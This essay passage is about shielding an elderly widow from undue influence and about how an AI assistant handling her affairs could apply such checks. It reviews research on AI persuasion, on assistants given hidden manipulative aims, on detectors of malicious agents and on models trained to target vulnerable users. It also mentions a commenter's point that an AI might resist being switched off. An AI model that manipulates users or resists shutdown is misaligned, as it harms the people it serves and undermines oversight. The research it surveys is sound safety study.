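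Ruth's will needs different treatment. It moves no money while she is alive, and she can revoke it at any time, so delaying it would give her little protection and could do real harm. In *White v Jones* (1995), a solicitor was slow to carry out an old man's instructions for a new will, and he died before it was ready. The House of Lords held that the daughters who would have benefited could sue the solicitor. Ruth's solicitor should see her alone, ask who supplied the terms, and let her sign promptly if she still wants to. He could then invite her back in a month or two for a second private conversation, which might show whether anything has changed.

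Her departure from the church calls for even less intervention, because there is no transaction to hold and nobody has the authority to stop her from leaving. Someone from the congregation could call to ask how she is, and could visit if the friend always answers the phone.

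## How would an AI assistant apply these checks for the person it serves?

An AI assistant that reads Ruth's messages, keeps her calendar and pays her bills could see all three of her decisions, while her solicitor, bank and congregation each see only one. It might also carry them out by booking the solicitor, sending the money and cancelling her monthly donation.

### Faithful service to an implanted wish

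Developers generally try to make an assistant do what its user wants. If the friend has frightened Ruth into wanting to send the money, an assistant that does what she wants helps the friend.

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised this problem in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), which considers a much larger contest. He asked whether people who control most of the world's resources could keep their share of influence over the long-run future while some AI systems pursued goals of their own. They could if, for any strategy such a system might use, a similar-sized group of people had an equally good one. He listed eleven ways this assumption could fail, and called one of them "persuasion as fragility". If an AI defines its goal as whatever Paul wants, an opponent can redirect it by changing what Paul wants, without attacking Paul or the AI. A system with a fixed goal, such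 as making paperclips, doesn't have this weakness.

To avoid persuasion completely, Ruth would have to see nobody, and the frightening friend already imposes that isolation on her. In a comment on the post, Lukas Finnveden made the general point that people also want to stay in touch with the rest of the world.

Another commenter, Wei Dai, argued that an AI that defers to its user will also respect the user's mistakes, which hostile systems can exploit. Christiano replied that he had in mind what users would want on reflection rather than what they happen to ask for. He also mentioned an AI that answers to "a hypothetical version of the user who is more secure", but didn't take a strong view on it. Wei Dai warned that an AI might resist its user's attempt to switch it off if it concludes that she would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano accepted that designers might want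 to keep an AI open to correction in every case.

An assistant that simply obeys Ruth will help the friend in the frightening history. If it instead follows its guess about what a more secure Ruth would want, it may overrule the real Ruth in the contented history. One of Christiano's earlier posts, quoted by Wei Dai, contains a narrower standard that seems to fit her better, under which an AI may help a person correct errors that the person would be able to recognise as errors. If the friend has lied about Ruth's children, Ruth can recognise the error once somebody shows it to her. But her fear of losing her only help may not be an error, in which case correcting her beliefs won't remove it.

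### How persuasive are AI systems?

The friend could use a chatbot to write to Ruth, and her own assistant could sway her without anyone intending it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

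| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the control chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, were paid for their preparation time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations.

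The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only matched the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and readers seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

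In the fourth experiment, an AI or one of 18 professional fundraisers tried to get people to donate to Save the Children from a £1 bonus. Compared with the control chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. The fundraising conversations had no detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. That is another reason for Ruth's solicitor to invite her back for a second conversation, though a friend or an assistant who talks to her every day could keep renewing the effect. The participants were also talking to strangers, and persuading someone with a fact-filled argument isn't in itself undue influence.

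Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested something closer to undue influence. They randomly assigned 233 people to a neutral assistant, one with a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option, or one with the same aim and a set of psychological tactics. Participants made hypothetical choices about purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones.

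When the assistant had only a hidden aim, people switched to a harmful option in 42% of emotional cases, compared with 13% for the neutral assistant. In financial cases the rate was about 61%, compared with 28% for the neutral assistant in the results section or 36% in the abstract. Adding the tactics did not increase these rates.

Most participants found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the financial cases, 13% of participants whose assistant had only a hidden aim mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked directly. Ruth's opinion of an assistant is therefore weak evidence that it is safe. Sabour and colleagues excluded people at risk of distress and used no real money, so their rates may not apply to someone in her position.

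### What differs from a bank?

A bank has to gather information before it can check a decision, but Ruth's assistant may already have far more than any check needs, because it reads her messages to answer them and her calendar to arrange lifts. Protecting her privacy therefore means limiting what the assistant uses, remembers and discloses, rather than what it collects. The suggestions below are inferences from the earlier principles and have not been tested in practice.

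The assistant could use the friend's text about Thursday to arrange a lift that day, but not to assess the friendship. This follows Nissenbaum's idea that information should flow according to the terms on which people shared it. If an unusual decision triggers a check, the assistant could look up the friend's role and who first mentioned the £40,000, and leave the other messages alone.

The assistant's memory needs a stricter limit, because an assistant that saves notes about everything will end up with a record of Ruth's friends. Saving a note that the friend "seems controlling" is relationship monitoring, even if nobody set the assistant up to do it.

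Anyone who picks up Ruth's unlocked phone can question the assistant. The friend might ask whether Ruth has talked to her daughter about the will, and the daughter might ask how often the friend visits. The assistant should answer neither question, and should keep anything Ruth tells it during an inquiry behind a separate password.

The assistant can also ask Ruth about a payment before it sends any instruction to the bank, while she can still change her mind without consequence. But unlike a clerk at the counter, who can see the friend standing next to Ruth, the assistant can't reliably tell which of them is typing. Turning on the camera or microphone to find out would record every visitor, so for the largest decisions it seems better for a person to see her.

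### Reading conversations for manipulation

Software could instead read conversations and look for manipulation. Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025), in *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, tested this on AI assistants. They used the language models Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o to generate conversations between assistants and simulated users about eight kinds of decision, from lunch to moving abroad. They told about a fifth of the assistants to lead the user to a decision that contradicted the user's own goals.

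The detector, also a language model, summarised what each speaker seemed to intend and then judged whether the assistant was manipulative. One version gave a yes or no, and the other gave a score from 0 to 10, with a cutoff of 2. The table pools the counts from all eight kinds of decision, with the range across them in brackets.

| | Yes/no answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative assistants caught (recall) | 27% (18–52%) | 80% (70–86%) |
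| Flags that were correct (precision) | 96% (90–100%) | 90% (72–100%) |
| Honest assistants wrongly flagged | 0.2% | 2.0% |

The abstract mentions zero false positives, but the detailed counts include 15 for the yes/no answer and 129 for the score. Pi and colleagues also picked the cutoff because it performed best, so the score would probably perform somewhat worse on new conversations.

If one conversation in a hundred were manipulative, instead of about one in five, and the error rates stayed the same, 54% of the alarms from the yes/no answer would be correct, and 29% of those from the score. Someone who had two conversations a day would get about 14 false alarms a year from the score.

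Skilled manipulation was also harder to detect. Malicious assistants that planned their approach got lower manipulation scores, and simulated users accepted their advice 36% of the time after a second exchange, compared with 6% for assistants that did not plan. No real people took part, and newer models may be better at both manipulation and detection.

For Ruth, the larger problem is that the friend talks to her in the kitchen, so there is no text for a detector to read. Recording their conversations would be relationship monitoring. The detector seems more useful for checking the assistant's own messages to Ruth, which doesn't require reading the friend's.

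### Estimating how a system changes people

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll and colleagues studied the software that chooses which posts or videos a person sees. They trained a model on records of past behaviour to forecast how users' preferences would change under a given recommender. A designer can compare that forecast with how preferences would change without the system's interference, treat the natural change as safe, and penalise a recommender that shifts preferences far from it. In simulations, this avoided manipulation while keeping users engaged.

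The same idea suggests a better measure of a value reversal. A protector would compare Ruth's churchgoing with a forecast of what she would have done without the friend, rather than with her past, because some widows stop going to church on their own. But Carroll's method learns from many users of one system, and Ruth has one friend, so her forecast would have to come from other widows. That would make it a peer-group baseline, with the usual bias against unusual people.

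A developer could more easily apply the idea to its own assistant by giving two versions to randomly chosen groups and checking whether one group changes its beneficiaries or donations more often. This test is an inference from Carroll's work, and it would detect the assistant's influence, not a friend's.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) shows that training methods that treat preferences as fixed can reward a system for changing what people want. It also compares eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences, and finds that each risks either unwanted influence or too much caution. For example, an assistant that served only Ruth's original preferences would hold her to her church, while one that served whatever she ended up wanting would have a reason to steer her toward wants that are easy to satisfy.

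In a follow-up, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to target them and behaved well with everyone else. A developer that tests an assistant on average users could therefore miss its effect on someone frightened, like Ruth. None of this work is enough to determine whether her loss of faith was her own.

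### What do developers' rules cover?

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. In it, OpenAI commits not to allow its models to be used for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy", and to safeguard users' privacy. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company doesn't train models to choose which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. The same reasoning supports letting Ruth make a gift that her assistant's developer would think unwise.

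Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, similarly tells them to respect people's choices about their own lives and not to influence people by bypassing their reason. Under both companies' rules, an assistant also treats instructions inside an email or web page as information, not commands. If the friend emails Ruth "send the £40,000 today", her assistant should not obey. But this rule does not protect her if the friend gets her to type the request herself.

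On contacting other people, the closest existing feature is described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). An adult user can name one other adult, who has a week to accept. It works as follows:

1. Automated systems detect that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that raises a serious safety concern.
2. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
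3. Trained staff review the situation, usually aiming to do so within an hour.
4. If they share the concern, the contact gets a short message giving the general reason and encouraging them to check in. It contains no chat details or transcripts.

The feature covers only self-harm, and several of its rules would need to change for undue influence. The user's only contact could be the influencer. A friend who reads Ruth's phone would see the warning and could get her to remove the contact, which users can do at any time. But the human review and the short message are worth copying. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that the setup may be hard for someone already in crisis, which is a reason for Ruth to choose her contacts early.

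### A design for Ruth's assistant

The following design is an untested proposal, and its limits are examples. Ruth agrees to the triggers in advance, preferably while alone.

| Trigger | What the assistant stores beforehand | First response |
|---|---|---|
| A payment above £10,000 | Nothing | Questions |
| Payments to one private person that add up to £10,000 | A running total for each person | Questions |
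| A new will, power of attorney or house sale | Nothing | An offer to book a private meeting with a solicitor |
| A break with a commitment Ruth wrote down | Her own note | One reminder, with no delay |
| A change to the triggers or the reviewer | The current settings | A message to the existing reviewer |

The only standing information the assistant keeps about Ruth's friends is a running total for each one, recorded as a name and a sum. It keeps no notes on visits, moods or quarrels. When an inquiry ends, it deletes whatever it looked up and keeps only the decision and the outcome.

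The assistant asks questions before any delay. For the £40,000 gift, it starts with the least private of the questions suggested for the bank. It uses short wording that Ruth has approved and doesn't argue for or against the gift. Short wording alone is not enough to avoid swaying her, because the AI that Hackenburg and colleagues slowed to human speed was still as persuasive as coached debaters. The assistant can state facts that Ruth can check, such as her right to revoke a will, but it should leave advice to a person.

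That person is an outside reviewer, perhaps a retired solicitor or someone from an advice charity. The reviewer must not work for the developer, depend on the friend or stand to inherit. The assistant sends the reviewer the decision, the friend's role and Ruth's answers, but none of her messages. The reviewer can ask the assistant to wait up to three days while they arrange to see Ruth alone. After that, Ruth can insist that the assistant go ahead.

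Suppose that, in the contented history, Ruth asks the assistant to send the money, explains about the flat in one line, and says the rest is private. The assistant has no reason to ask for a longer delay. In the frightening history, the friend may be holding the phone and type the same explanation, and the questions alone would not catch this. Ruth could guard against it by agreeing that the reviewer will always speak to her before a payment above £25,000, whatever the answers are. In the contented history, this would only add one telephone call.

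If the friend answers that call, the reviewer can ask to see Ruth in person, as the bank would. The assistant can hold back only its own action. Ruth, or someone using her name, could still send the money through a banking app, so the bank's temporary hold and the solicitor's independent advice remain necessary.

### Objections to the design

Ruth may find it insulting that a tool she pays for asks her to explain herself, but she chose the triggers and can insist on her decision. This is a good justification for asking her a question, but a weaker one for making her wait three days, because her values may have changed since she agreed to the wait. She could go over the triggers with the reviewer every year, which would keep her consent up to date but give the friend a regular opportunity to weaken them.

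The friend can also try to get the settings changed. One defence is to let Ruth tighten a trigger immediately but make her wait a week to loosen one, and have the reviewer speak to her during that week. Replacing the reviewer would also take a week, and the old reviewer would hear about it. The drawback is that Ruth has to wait a week even when she really wants the change.

Ruth should be able to switch the assistant off at once, because of the danger Wei Dai described. But the friend could tell her to switch it off, so the reviewer should receive one message that she has done so, which would be the only protection left. If the friend was already in control when Ruth set up the assistant, the friend may have chosen the reviewer, and the design would fail.

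The developer could also influence Ruth. It writes the default triggers and suggests the wording of the questions, and a company that also sold investments might word the questions to discourage withdrawals. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that firms that build the most persuasive systems could gain power by choosing which positions those systems argue for. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages, the instructions a developer gives a model in the background, to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. The promise covers OpenAI's own products, and Ruth has no practical way to check that OpenAI keeps it.

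Developers could publish the questions, and the reviewer could read everything the assistant wrote to Ruth about a flagged decision. This might expose a crude sales pitch. But if an assistant makes a million users slightly less likely to give money away, no reviewer will notice it in one client's conversations. Detecting influence that small would take an outside auditor with access to the results of comparisons between versions of the assistant, which the developer would have to share voluntarily or be required to share by law.
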